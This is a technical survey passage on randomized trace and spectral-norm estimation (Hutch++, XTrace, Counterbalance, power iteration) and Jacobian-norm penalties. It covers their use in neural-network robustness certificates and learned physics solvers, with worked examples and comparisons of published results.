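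For a Jacobian, only the first step needs both a forward and a reverse pass per product. The later steps need only the squared lengths of Jacobian-vector products, so 402 products take 402 forward and 101 reverse passes. That total of 503 is about half the 1,000 reverse passes needed to compute the whole Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 scores. But Hutch++ needs more memory because it stores Q. At four bytes an entry, 101 columns take about 61 megabytes for a 150,528-value image and 10 gigabytes for 25 million weights.

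### Why no method can do much better

An older lower bound of order 1/ε² applies only to algorithms that use just the numbers zᵀAz. It does not apply to Hutch++, which uses the whole vector Az. To find out whether another way of using these vectors could do better than Hutch++, Meyer and colleagues recast trace estimation as a communication problem.

Alice and Bob each hold a list of n signs, s and t, and must decide whether the inner product s·t is at least √n or at most −√n. Any method that succeeds with probability 2/3 requires them to exchange on the order of n bits. If they arrange their lists as √n × √n matrices S and T and let Z = S + T, the trace of ZᵀZ is 2n + 2s·t, so an estimate with relative error of about 1/√n is enough to decide. To compute one product with ZᵀZ, they exchange a few vectors of length √n, or roughly √n·log n bits. So they need at least on the order of √n/log n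 products, which is 1/(ε log(1/ε)) when ε = 1/√n.

This bound covers algorithms that choose each vector after seeing earlier results, provided the vectors have limited numerical precision. Epperly reports that Meyer later removed the logarithm, so order 1/ε is optimal. The result is for the worst positive semidefinite matrix, and the error can fall much faster than 1/m on easier ones. It also doesn't cover methods that exploit known structure, such as a network's layers.

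### Fast-decaying and equal eigenvalues

The table compares root-mean-square relative errors after 60 products with each of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. One has eigenvalues 1, 0.7, 0.7² and so on, and the other is the identity matrix. All probes are Gaussian.

| Method | Eigenvalues shrinking by a factor of 0.7 | 1,000 equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | 7.7% | 0.58% |
| Hutch++ | at most 0.09% | 0.99% |

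The top 20 eigenvalues of the first matrix make up 99.9% of its trace, and Hutch++ uses 20 probes to search for them. Hutchinson's estimator would need about 400,000 probes to match the error bound of Hutch++, although 1,000 matrix-vector products give the trace exactly.

In the identity matrix, 20 directions account for only 2% of the trace. Finding them barely reduces the variance and leaves only 20 probes to estimate the other 98%. Epperly shows that the resulting error is about √3 times that of Hutchinson's estimator. The difference matters little in practice because both errors are small.

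### Leaving out one probe at a time

Hutch++ always spends two thirds of its products on the subspace, even when this does little to reduce the error. It also uses each random probe either to find the subspace or to estimate the rest of the trace, but never for both. Averaging the estimate over every way of dividing the probes between these two uses would lower the variance, but with m = 60 there are about 138 billion ways to assign 20 of the 40 probes to each.

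In *XTrace*, Epperly, Tropp and Webber (2023) found a way to use every probe twice with less computation. XTrace draws m/2 probes. It sets one aside, builds the subspace from the others, computes the trace there exactly, and estimates the remainder with the probe it set aside. It repeats this for each probe and averages the m/2 results. Each result is unbiased because the subspace doesn't depend on the probe left out.

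The subspaces differ by only one direction, so XTrace avoids the heavy computation of building each one from scratch. It multiplies A by all the probes at once and factors the result as QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is upper triangular. If sᵢ is the i-th column of the inverse of Rᵀ, scaled to length 1, then leaving out probe i replaces the projection QQᵀ with Q(I − sᵢsᵢᵀ)Qᵀ. The algorithm therefore needs only m/2 products of A with the probes and m/2 with the columns of Q.

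For positive semidefinite matrices, a variant called XNysTrace uses the Nyström approximation, which builds a low-rank copy of A from the products AΩ alone, where the columns of Ω are the probes:

A ≈ AΩ(ΩᵀAΩ)⁻¹(AΩ)ᵀ.

This saves the second round of products. Persson, Cortinovis and Kressner had already used the approximation in Nyström++, which uses separate probes for the remainder. With m products, Hutch++ builds an approximation of rank m/3, XTrace one of rank about m/2, and XNysTrace one of rank about m. If each eigenvalue is α times the one before, the errors shrink roughly like α^(m/3), α^(m/2) and α^m.

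Epperly's 2025 thesis compares the methods on four positive definite 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, with 1,000 trials for each. When the eigenvalues decayed steadily, either exponentially or as 1/i², XNysTrace was the most accurate, followed by XTrace, Hutch++ and then Hutchinson's estimator, which was far less accurate. When the eigenvalues were spread evenly between 1 and 3, Hutchinson's estimator was the most accurate, by a small factor.

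The fourth matrix had 50 eigenvalues of 1 and 950 of 0.001. XTrace's error dropped about a thousandfold at around 100 products, once its subspace could hold all 50 directions with eigenvalue 1, and Hutch++'s error dropped similarly at around 150. XNysTrace began to improve at 50 products but then converged more slowly, and the other two overtook it. Its error depends on the sum of the small eigenvalues, while the other two methods' errors depend on the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 31 times smaller here.

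After the algorithm removes the probes' components in the subspace, their lengths vary randomly, which causes part of the remaining error. Rescaling the probes to a fixed length made Hutch++ 50 times more accurate on this matrix at 300 products. For general-purpose software, Epperly recommends XTrace with this rescaling, or either XTrace or XNysTrace if the matrix is positive semidefinite.

### An error estimate that runs low

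XTrace produces ℓ = m/2 separate estimates of the trace, t₁ to t_ℓ, and their spread gives an error estimate without further products:

err² = Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)² / (ℓ(ℓ − 1)),

where t̄ is their average. This is the usual squared standard error of a mean, which assumes independent estimates. These estimates share most of their probes. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, Epperly and colleagues prove that the expected value of err² is the true mean squared error multiplied by

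(1 − ρ)/(1 + (ℓ − 1)ρ).

They found that ρ is usually small and positive, so the error estimate tends to be slightly too small. When ℓ is large, even a small correlation can make the estimate much too small. With ℓ = 50 and ρ = 0.06, the factor is 0.24, and the estimated error is about half the true one.

In the thesis, the estimate was usually within a factor of 1.5 of the true error. It was least accurate for the matrix with 50 large eigenvalues at 100 products, where it was only about 0.3 times the true error. Epperly and colleagues found that the two differed by up to a factor of 3.2 in a quantum physics problem. When they used the estimate to decide how many products to compute, they set the tolerance at 10⁻⁴ to reach an accuracy of 10⁻³.

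An engineer who adds this error estimate to the trace estimate and treats the sum as an upper bound could therefore certify too large a radius. Doubling the error estimate would not have covered the worst case in the thesis, and no multiplier is proven to work in every case. A standard error measures the typical error, so even when it is correct, the error in a single run can exceed it.

Hutch++ allows a safer margin because its last step uses fresh probes. Once Q is fixed, the remainder of a positive semidefinite matrix is also a fixed positive semidefinite matrix, so the one-sided bound for Gaussian probes applies to it. With 74 such probes, the estimate of the remainder falls below half its true value with probability less than 1%. The exactly computed part of the trace plus twice the estimated remainder is therefore an upper bound on the trace with at least 99% probability. If the remainder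 is 1% of the trace, this bound is typically about 1% too high. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the bound is almost twice the trace, which makes the bound on the Frobenius norm about 40% too high.

### Matrices with negative eigenvalues

The proof for Hutch++ uses the fact that a positive semidefinite matrix has no negative eigenvalues to cancel positive ones in the trace. For matrices with eigenvalues of both signs, such as most network Hessians, Meyer and colleagues bound the error by ε times the nuclear norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values.

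A symmetric matrix with 505 eigenvalues of 1 and 495 of −1 has a trace of 10 but a nuclear norm of 1,000. With 402 products, the variance bound allows a standard deviation of 10, as large as the trace, while Hutchinson's estimator with 402 Gaussian probes has a standard deviation of 2.2. The safer margin above also fails, because the remainder may have a negative trace.

Hutch++ can still help if a few eigenvalues are much larger in absolute value than the rest, since its first step finds large negative eigenvalues as well as large positive ones. Meyer and colleagues used it to count triangles in a network of votes among Wikipedia editors. The matrix had both positive and negative eigenvalues, and Hutch++ clearly outperformed Hutchinson's estimator. XNysTrace is unsuitable for such matrices because its approximation requires a positive semidefinite matrix.

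### Jacobian traces in generative models

Some generative models turn random noise into data by moving a point z along a path whose velocity f(z, t) is the output of a network. Training such a model by maximum likelihood requires the trace of the Jacobian J of f with respect to z, which measures how fast the flow expands or compresses volume. J is square because z and f have the same dimension, so the trace is of J itself, not of JᵀJ. FFJORD, one such model, uses Hutchinson's estimator at every step along the path, and the errors accumulate.

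Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*, replaced Hutchinson's estimator with Hutch++. Computing a new Q at each of 100 steps made training about ten times as slow as with FFJORD, so they kept each Q for 10 steps, assuming that the dominant directions change slowly. An outdated Q leaves the estimate unbiased, and reusing Q did little harm in their tests on a two-dimensional spiral pattern. The advantage of Hutch++ over FFJORD grew when they stretched the spirals to two and four times their width.

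They also added Hutch++ to several models based on Schrödinger bridges, which learn random paths between noise and data. Lower values are better in every row.

| Task and measure | Hutchinson | Hutch++ |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in medical records, 10% of values hidden (root mean squared error) | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Forecasting electricity use (a score for probabilistic forecasts) | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Modelling MNIST digits (bits per dimension) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
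| Modelling CIFAR-10 photographs (bits per dimension) | 2.96 | 2.93 |

The improvements are consistent but mostly small, and the published tables do not report variation across training runs. The theoretical justification is weaker. Liu and colleagues say that the positive semidefinite assumption "always holds" because they focus on matrices with large eigenvalues, but large eigenvalues can be negative. For example, the flow f(z) = −z, which pulls every point straight towards the origin, has the Jacobian −I. Jacobians of learned flows need not even be symmetric, so in general only the weaker nuclear-norm guarantee applies to them.

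## Bounding the largest singular value with random probes

A certificate needs an upper bound on σ₁, the spectral norm of the Jacobian J. Even a perfect trace estimate gives only the Frobenius norm, which is larger by a factor of √ρ, where ρ is the stable rank. For a convolutional layer with a stable rank of 220, that factor is about 15. Other methods get closer to σ₁ with a few matrix-vector products, but some can underestimate it.

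### A bound from two traces

Let A be a symmetric n × n matrix whose eigenvalues have mean μ and standard deviation s. Its largest eigenvalue λ₁ satisfies

λ₁ ≤ μ + s√(n − 1).

Two traces determine the right-hand side, since μ = tr(A)/n and s² = tr(A²)/n − μ². The bound is Samuelson's inequality from statistics, which Wolkowicz and Styan applied to eigenvalues in 1980.

To prove it, let dᵢ = λᵢ − μ. These deviations add up to zero, so d₁ = −(d₂ + … + dₙ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

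d₁² ≤ (n − 1)(d₂² + … + dₙ²) = (n − 1)(ns² − d₁²),

and solving for d₁ gives d₁ ≤ s√(n − 1). The bound is exact when all the other eigenvalues are equal. In the toy classifier, JᵀJ has only two eigenvalues, 45 and 5, so μ = 25, s = 20 and the bound is exactly 45. This gives the true spectral norm, √45, where the Frobenius norm gave √50.

The bound is never larger than ‖A‖_F, but its tightness depends on the choice of A. Suppose a classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 scores has a Jacobian J with 1,000 singular values of 1. The Frobenius norm of J is 31.6. The two-trace bound gives σ₁ ≤ 5.6 when applied to JᵀJ, which has 149,528 zero eigenvalues. It gives σ₁ ≤ 1, the exact value, when applied to JJᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues but no zero eigenvalues.

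*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to the weight Hessians of very small three-layer networks. It derives both traces in closed form, so its bound has no sampling error. At 353 points where training had settled, the bound was close to the true largest eigenvalue. The bound suits weight Hessians, which tend to have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, because it is exact when one eigenvalue is positive and the rest are zero. A follow-up, *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), uses the gradient of the bound as a training penalty, but the formulas still cover only three-layer networks.

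The bound is loose for large matrices with a wide spread of eigenvalues. Sharma and Mishra (2026), in *Randomized Estimation of T-Eigenvalues of T-SPD Tensors*, studied three-index arrays whose eigenvalues are those of an associated symmetric matrix. On random examples, the bound was about 70% too large for n = 20 and 120% too large for n = 40. For a matrix from a heat-flow problem with n = 16,384, it was about 28 times too large.

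### When the traces are estimates

If A is available only through matrix-vector products, Hutchinson's method can estimate both traces from the same probes. Sharma and Mishra warn that the resulting bound estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. In their trials, it fell below the true eigenvalue about 1.5% of the time with 30 sign probes and never with 100.

Those rates depend on how much slack the exact bound has, and in the toy case it has none. The probe (1, 1) gives 90 for the trace and 4,050 for the trace of the square, and (1, −1) gives 10 and 50. A bound computed from one probe is therefore 45 or 5 with equal probability. The value 5 would give a certified radius of 1.90, although the label changes at 1.18. More probes reduce the shortfall but hardly change how often it happens. The estimated bound is too low whenever fewer than half the probes have matching signs, which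 happens 46% of the time with 100 probes.

Sharma and Mishra recommend either using more probes with a safety margin or computing the traces exactly. For a network Jacobian, computing the exact trace of (JJᵀ)² generally requires the full matrix J, and an engineer who has J could compute the spectral norm directly.

### Power iteration approaches from below

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes power iteration as the standard way to estimate the spectral norm of a linear layer. The method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with JᵀJv and rescales it, then estimates the norm as ‖Jv‖/‖v‖. Each multiplication turns v towards the direction that J stretches most. In the toy case, the true norm is 6.708. The starting vector (2, 1) gives an estimate of 6.40, and one multiplication improves it to 6.704.

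No vector is stretched by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate is always a lower bound. Stopping early therefore gives a value of L that is too small and a radius that is too large. The estimate can also appear to have settled when it has not. Starting from (1, −0.98), which is almost perpendicular to the dominant direction, successive estimates are 2.24, 2.31, 4.59 and 6.65. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 5% would report 2.31, about a third of the true norm, and the resulting radius of 1.84 would be too large. A random starting direction is at least this unfavourable about 0.6% of the time.

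Sharma and Mishra give a bound on the shortfall, based on earlier work by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski. After q multiplications by a positive definite matrix A, the relative shortfall is at most

0.68 (n/δ²)(λ₂/λ₁)^(2q)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Using it requires the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues, which is usually unknown. The ratio was 0.987 for one of their heat-flow matrices, with n = 1,800. Guaranteeing an error below 1% with 99% probability would take about 800 multiplications. After 30, the estimate was about 2% too low.

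Sharma and Mishra used an estimate of the largest eigenvalue that was only 2.2% too low to set up Chebyshev iteration, an equation solver that needs an interval containing every eigenvalue, and the solver diverged. When they raised the estimate by 10%, it finished in 216 steps, compared with 209 for the exact eigenvalue. With the two-trace bound, which was about 28 times too large, it took 1,127 steps. Overestimates do more harm to a certificate, because overestimating L by some factor shrinks the radius by the same factor.

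Some published certificates have relied on power iteration. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) used between one and ten iterations per training update, then ran it to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ before reporting certified accuracy. This tolerance limits the change between successive estimates, not their distance from the true norm. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, rejected power iteration because it converges from below and can fail from a bad starting vector. They also traced one flaw they exploited in the earlier program to a mistake in the rescaling step.

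Gram iteration, their replacement for power iteration, approaches the norm from above. On a network for handwritten digits, the earlier program certified 95.76% of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and theirs certified 95.74%. Power iteration had evidently come very close to the true norms in this network, but only the 95.74% figure rests on proved upper bounds.

### Upper bounds from Gaussian probes

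A single Gaussian probe x gives an upper bound with a known chance of failure. Let g be the component of x along the direction that J stretches most. Then ‖Jx‖ is at least σ₁|g|, and g is a standard normal number. For a multiplier θ, the bound θ‖Jx‖ can fall short of σ₁ only if |g| is at most 1/θ, so

P(θ‖Jx‖ ≤ σ₁) ≤ √(2/π)/θ.

The inequality holds for every matrix, but with one probe, a failure probability of 5% requires θ = 16, which makes the bound very loose. If we take the largest of three independent probes, the bound fails only if all three are too small. The failure probability is then at most the cube of the single-probe value, so θ drops to 2.17 for the same 5%.

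This calibration protects against matrices with one nonzero singular value, for which ‖Jx‖ equals σ₁|g| and can be close to zero. When the stable rank is high, ‖Jx‖ is close to the Frobenius norm and well above σ₁, so multiplying it by 2.17 adds to the overestimate. But an engineer who doesn't know the stable rank can't safely omit the multiplier.

A bound in the style of Dixon, who studied random norm estimates in 1983, spends the same three products differently. It is

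θ · max(√‖JᵀJx₁‖, ‖Jx₂‖),

with independent probes x₁ and x₂. Its failure probability is at most (2/π)/θ³, so 5% requires θ = 2.34.

### Counterbalance

Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, proposed a bound called Counterbalance, which also uses three products:

T = θ √( (‖JᵀJx₁‖/‖Jx₁‖)² + ‖Jx₂‖² ).

The first term comes from power iteration, and the second is an ordinary Gaussian probe. Two of the products must run one after the other, and the third can run in parallel.

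The two terms are reliable for opposite kinds of spectrum. If J has one nonzero singular value, the first term equals σ₁ for any x₁, so T is at least θσ₁ even if the second term is close to zero. If J has many singular values of similar size, the first term may be well below σ₁, but the second is close to the Frobenius norm, which is far above σ₁.

In the toy case, take x₁ = (2, 1) and x₂ = (0.5, −0.6). The first term is 6.67 and the second is only 1.80, because x₂ lies close to the direction that J stretches least. Together they give 6.91. Multiplying this by θ = 1.76, the value for a 5% failure probability, gives a bound of 12.2. The certified radius is 0.35, compared with 0.63 from the exact norm.

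Neither term is enough alone. Naumov and colleagues prove that the multiplier needed to turn the first term into an upper bound grows with the stable rank. At a 5% failure probability, the multiplier is 5.1 for a stable rank of 1.1. If we know only that a matrix has 784 columns, we have to allow for a stable rank as high as 784, which requires a multiplier of 446.

### Choosing θ without knowing the matrix

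After dividing T² by θ²σ₁², the bound fails exactly when

Q + g² + R ≤ 1/θ².

Here Q is the square of the first term, divided by σ₁². The second term contributes g², from the component of x₂ along the dominant direction, and R, from all the other directions. Q, g² and R are nonnegative, so failure requires all three to be small at once.

The distributions of Q and R depend on the unknown singular values. Naumov and colleagues bound them using only two numbers, the stable rank and the sum of (σᵢ/σ₁)⁴, and then search numerically for the combination that makes failure most likely. They need this search only for stable ranks between 1 and 7. Above 7, they can divide the remaining singular values into three groups, and each group's contribution is no more likely to be very small than one squared normal variable. The failure probability is then at most the chance that four independent squared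 normal variables sum to 1/θ² or less.

| Allowed failure probability | θ for Counterbalance | θ for three Gaussian probes | Least favourable stable rank for Counterbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 2.17 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 3.70 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 6.45 | 7.98 | 1.01 |

An engineer can read θ from the table before seeing the matrix. The proof covers every matrix, but the constants depend on the numerical search having found the true maximum. The chosen values leave some room for error. At θ = 1.76, the largest failure probability found was 4.5%.

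The worst-case matrices have one dominant singular value and a little weight on the others. For a stable rank of 7 or more, the failure probability at θ = 1.76 is at most 1.2%, and an engineer who knew the stable rank was this high could use θ = 1.19 instead.

### Tests

Naumov and colleagues compared the three bounds on matrices scaled to have a spectral norm of 1, with a failure probability of 5%. The table shows the mean absolute error for five of these matrices. An error of 1 means that the bound was typically about twice the true norm.

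| Matrix | Stable rank | Counterbalance | Three Gaussian probes | Dixon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One singular value of 1, ten of 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| Hilbert matrix | 1.15 | 1.01 | 2.04 | 1.65 |
| One singular value of 1, ten of 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.99 | 3.77 | 3.26 |
| Derivative of a matrix exponential | 40 | 8.65 | 13.46 | 13.44 |
| Jacobian of a ResNet layer | 220 | 25.82 | 36.78 | 38.60 |

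The ResNet matrix, the 784 × 784 Jacobian of one convolutional layer for a 28 × 28 image, is the most relevant to certification. Counterbalance had the smallest error of the three, but its bound was still about 27 times the true norm. It never failed on this matrix, so the 5% allowance loosened the bound unnecessarily. On the matrix with ten singular values of 0.1, it failed 4.5% of the time, close to the limit.

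The errors reported for the ResNet layer do not quite match the stated settings. The Dixon bound for this matrix is in effect 2.34‖Jx₂‖, so its average of 39.6 implies an average ‖Jx₂‖ of about 17. Counterbalance is always at least θ‖Jx₂‖, so with θ = 1.76 it should have averaged at least 29.8. The reported average of 26.8 corresponds to a θ of about 1.58, for which the proved failure probability is between 4.5% and 9.4%. At θ = 1.76, Counterbalance would still have been the tightest of the three, but it would have overestimated by a factor of about 30.

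Naumov and colleagues also tested a bound that Hochstenbach published in 2013, based on the Lanczos method. Like power iteration, this method multiplies repeatedly by J and Jᵀ, but it combines all the vectors it produces instead of keeping only the last. Its products define a polynomial that grows quickly beyond the part of the spectrum already found. If σ₁ were far beyond that part, the products would almost certainly have been larger. The exception is when the starting vector has almost no component along the dominant direction. The probability of such a start is known, which gives a probabilistic upper limit on σ₁.

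With two sequential products, this bound was tighter than Counterbalance on the last three matrices in the table, including the ResNet layer, and looser on the first two. A practical drawback is that computing the bound requires finding a root of the polynomial, and the search must start from an upper bound on the Frobenius norm.

### What a factor of 27 does to a radius

A bound 27 times too large makes the certified radius 27 times too small. The toy classifier's radius would drop from 0.63 to 0.023.

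A large overestimate of the Lipschitz constant can make an image classifier's certificate useless. For the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, even the exact constant would give a radius of at most about 0.07, and overestimating it by a factor of 27 would reduce that radius to 0.0026. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one step in a single colour value, is 0.0039, so the certificate would not cover any altered 8-bit image.

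The bound becomes far looser if an engineer bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. If each of ten layers has a bound 27 times too large, the result is about 200 trillion times larger than the product of the true norms.

### Multiplying more than once

Most of the factor of 27 comes from the term ‖Jx₂‖, which is close to the Frobenius norm. Repeating Counterbalance with new probes can reduce the multiplier, but it cannot bring the bound much below the Frobenius norm, which is about 15 times too large for this layer.

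Spending the extra products on repeated multiplication works much better. The Gaussian probe inequality holds for every matrix, including (JᵀJ)^q, whose spectral norm is σ₁^(2q). Applying it to that matrix and taking the 2q-th root gives

σ₁ ≤ (θ‖(JᵀJ)^q x‖)^(1/(2q))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where θ = √(2/π)/δ. The computation is the same as in power iteration, except that the program keeps track of the total length of the vector instead of only its final rate of stretching. The root reduces both sources of looseness. On average, the bound is at most θ^(1/(2q)) · ρ^(1/(4q)) times the true norm.

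For a stable rank of 220 and a failure probability of 5%, the average overestimate is at most:

| Multiplications by JᵀJ | Matrix-vector products | Bound divided by true norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.15 |

Even the first row is better than Counterbalance on the ResNet layer, and it uses one product fewer. Counterbalance is better when one singular value dominates. For a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, its bound averages 2.4 times the true norm at θ = 1.76, compared with 3.3 for one multiplication by JᵀJ. It is also faster on parallel hardware because it never needs more than two products in sequence. But for a certificate that an engineer computes once and then relies on, 20 products are few compared with the 784 needed to compute the whole 784-column Jacobian.

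### Testing many matrices

A 5% failure probability applies to one matrix. If an engineer bounds a separate Jacobian for each of 10,000 test images, the expected number of failed bounds could be as high as 500. If the probes are independent and the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of at least one failure exceeds one half by the 14th image.

To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the engineer can divide that 5% equally among the matrices. For a network with 50 layers, this allows 0.1% per layer, which raises θ for Counterbalance from 1.76 to 6.45 and makes every bound about 3.7 times looser.

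It is better to run Counterbalance several times independently and take the largest bound, which fails only if every run's bound fails. At θ = 1.76, the probability that four runs all fail is at most 4.2 in a million. Over 10,000 images, the probability of at least one failure is at most 4.2%, and each image requires 12 products.

The repeated-multiplication bound also loosens slowly as the allowed failure probability falls, because the root reduces the effect of a larger θ. For a classifier with 1,000 scores, the stable rank is at most 1,000. With 20 products per image, lowering the failure probability from 5% for one image to 5% for all 10,000 together raises the limit on the average overestimate only from 1.37 times to 2.16 times.

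These calculations cover a finite list of matrices fixed before the engineer draws the probes, such as the weight matrices of a network's layers. They do not cover the Jacobians at all inputs within a certified radius, because there are infinitely many of them, and dividing the 5% failure probability equally among them would leave each with zero.

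## Jacobian norms: training penalties and a proof of fragility

The squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian J is the average of ‖Jz‖² over random sign vectors z, so a single matrix-vector product gives an unbiased estimate. Engineers use this identity during training to push the Jacobian towards zero at the training inputs. Theorists have used it to prove that certain untrained networks have large Jacobians and that small input changes therefore flip their output.

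### A penalty with one probe per step

The penalty adds λ‖J‖_F², averaged over the training inputs, to the ordinary loss, where λ sets its strength. It was already familiar in image classification when Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, adapted it to fluid simulation. They cite a 2017 paper by Sokolić and colleagues for the claim that it improves classifiers' accuracy on new data and their resistance to attack. One training step works as follows:

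1. Compute the network's outputs and the ordinary loss for a batch of inputs.
2. Draw a fresh sign vector u with one entry per output, and compute Jᵀu with one reverse pass.
3. Add λ‖Jᵀu‖² to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

Estimating the penalty takes one matrix-vector product per input. Differentiating through that product multiplies the computation by a constant that does not depend on the size of J. Computing the penalty exactly would take one product per output.

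A single probe can be badly wrong: for the toy Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), a forward-mode probe gives 90 or 10 instead of 50. Gradient descent can still work despite such errors because the gradient of an unbiased estimate is also unbiased. Suppose the four entries of the toy Jacobian are the trainable weights. The gradient of ‖Jz‖² with respect to J is 2Jzzᵀ, which has rows (6, 6) and (18, 18) for z = (1, 1), and rows (6, −6) and (−2, 2) for z = (1, −1). The average has rows (6, 0) and (8, 10), which is 2J, the exact gradient of ‖J‖_F². If the steps are small, J barely changes over many of them, and the errors largely cancel. The probes have to be redrawn at each step because training with fixed probes can lower the estimate without lowering the true norm.

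The noise limits the step size. If each step replaces J with J − aJzzᵀ, and the network has n inputs, the expected squared norm changes by a factor of 1 − 2a + a²n. The expected norm therefore shrinks only if a is below 2/n, whereas with the exact gradient it shrinks for any a below 2. This limit matters little when λ is small.

### Noise injection

Adding random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as the penalty. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, give the link in a clean form. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, then

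E‖F(x + ε) − F(x)‖² / σ² → ‖J‖_F² as σ → 0.

For small noise, F(x + ε) − F(x) is approximately Jε, and ε/σ is a Gaussian probe. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small pieces of the input space, so the approximation is exact when x + ε is in the same piece as x.

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, make the same connection for models of physical systems. Their derivation sets the average of the unsquared length ‖Jε‖ equal to ‖J‖_F, but that average is at most ‖J‖_F. For the toy classifier's two sign probes, the average is 6.32, while the Frobenius norm is 7.07. They conclude that noise injection ultimately penalises the Lipschitz constant, but the derivation covers only the Jacobian at a training input.

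The equivalence also weakens as the noise grows. The function F(x) = x² has a derivative of zero at x = 0, so the penalty there is zero, but noise changes the output by 3σ⁴ in mean square. A further difference arises because training usually compares the noisy output with a target y, not with F(x). To order σ², the expected squared error is then

‖F(x) − y‖² + σ²‖J‖_F² + σ² Σₖ (Fₖ(x) − yₖ) tr(Hₖ),

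where Hₖ is the input Hessian of output k. The last term vanishes only once the network fits its targets.

Walker and colleagues also explain how the penalty can change a network that already fits its training data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, F(x) = Jx, so any part of J that acts only on directions perpendicular to x does not affect the output at x. The ordinary loss at x therefore provides no gradient to remove that part, but noise and the penalty do. In their experiments, the networks fitted the training data long before they did well on test data. The penalty reduced the average wait for good test performance from 2,070 to 329 passes through the data on handwritten digits, and from 2,000 to 101 on a parity problem.

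### Learned solvers for fluids and other physical systems

A network can replace a slow physics simulator by predicting the next state of a system from the current one. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a long simulation. A small error e becomes approximately Je after one step, where J is the network's Jacobian. If J stretches errors by 5% at every step, they grow about 17,000-fold in 200 steps. Training on sequences of several predicted steps reduces this growth, but longer sequences require more memory.

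Nie and Suzuki penalise the Jacobian instead, using one sign probe per training step. A uniform penalty would blur shock waves, where a small change in the input should have a large effect. They therefore weight the penalty at each location by e^(−s), where a small auxiliary network predicts s, and add s/2 to the loss to keep the weight from falling to zero. If A is the local squared norm, the term ½(e^(−s)A + s) is smallest at s = log A, where it equals ½(1 + log A). In effect, the method penalises log A, which puts less pressure on large derivatives than penalising A itself. For a given s, the loss is linear in A, so the single-probe estimate remains unbiased.

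They tested the method on Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow. On a trajectory with a shock, the relative error after 200 steps was 14.9% with the adaptive penalty, 20.3% with a uniform penalty, 25.0% with no penalty and 30.3% with a hard limit on each layer's spectral norm. They then trained networks on flow past a cylinder at Reynolds numbers of 100 to 300 and tested them at 400, where the flow is more vigorous.

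| Training | Time (minutes) | Memory (GB) | Error after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step predictions | 7.6 | 3.0 | 76.7% |
| Five-step sequences | 61.8 | 12.3 | 70.7% |
| Ten-step sequences | 113.2 | 23.4 | 37.4% |
| Five steps, hard limit on layers | 62.3 | 10.2 | 43.1% |
| Five steps, adaptive Jacobian penalty | 76.4 | 14.2 | 10.6% |

The improvement is large, but the table has no row for a uniform penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the adaptive weighting. Adding the penalty to five-step training took 24% more time and 16% more memory, though Nie and Suzuki call the extra computation "virtually negligible". The adaptive penalty also made single predictions worse on some unfamiliar inputs. For Burgers' equation at low viscosity, it raised the one-step error from 0.9% to 3.6%.

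A neural differential equation uses a network g to predict a system's rate of change, and a standard numerical solver turns those rates into a trajectory. In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) penalise the Jacobian of the error f − g, where f is the true rate of change. This pushes the network's derivatives towards the correct values rather than zero. One version estimates this Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm with ten Gaussian probes and requires knowing f. The other uses only the directions in which the training trajectories move, and estimates the true derivatives from the data.

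The table gives the mean squared error on test trajectories of 640 to 10,000 steps. Short training used sequences of two to five steps, and longer training used five to ten. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a chaotic flame front.

| System (numbers in its state) | Short training | Longer training | Short, random probes | Short, trajectory directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orbiting bodies (4) | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.017 | 0.010 | 264 |
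| Rotating rigid body (3) | 14,100 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (256) | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 | 850,000 | 3.6 |

Both penalties prevented most of the divergence, but random probes are a poor choice for the first two systems. The exact Jacobian would take only four products for the first and three for the second, so ten probes take more work and add noise. For the flame front, ten probes save a lot of work, but the result was much worse than with longer training. Janvier and colleagues attribute this to the size of the true Jacobian, which makes the penalty hard to tune. They also describe drawing ten directions "for each experiment". If those directions stayed fixed throughout training, that could be another cause, because the network could have corrected its Jacobian along them and left the other 246 dimensions wrong.

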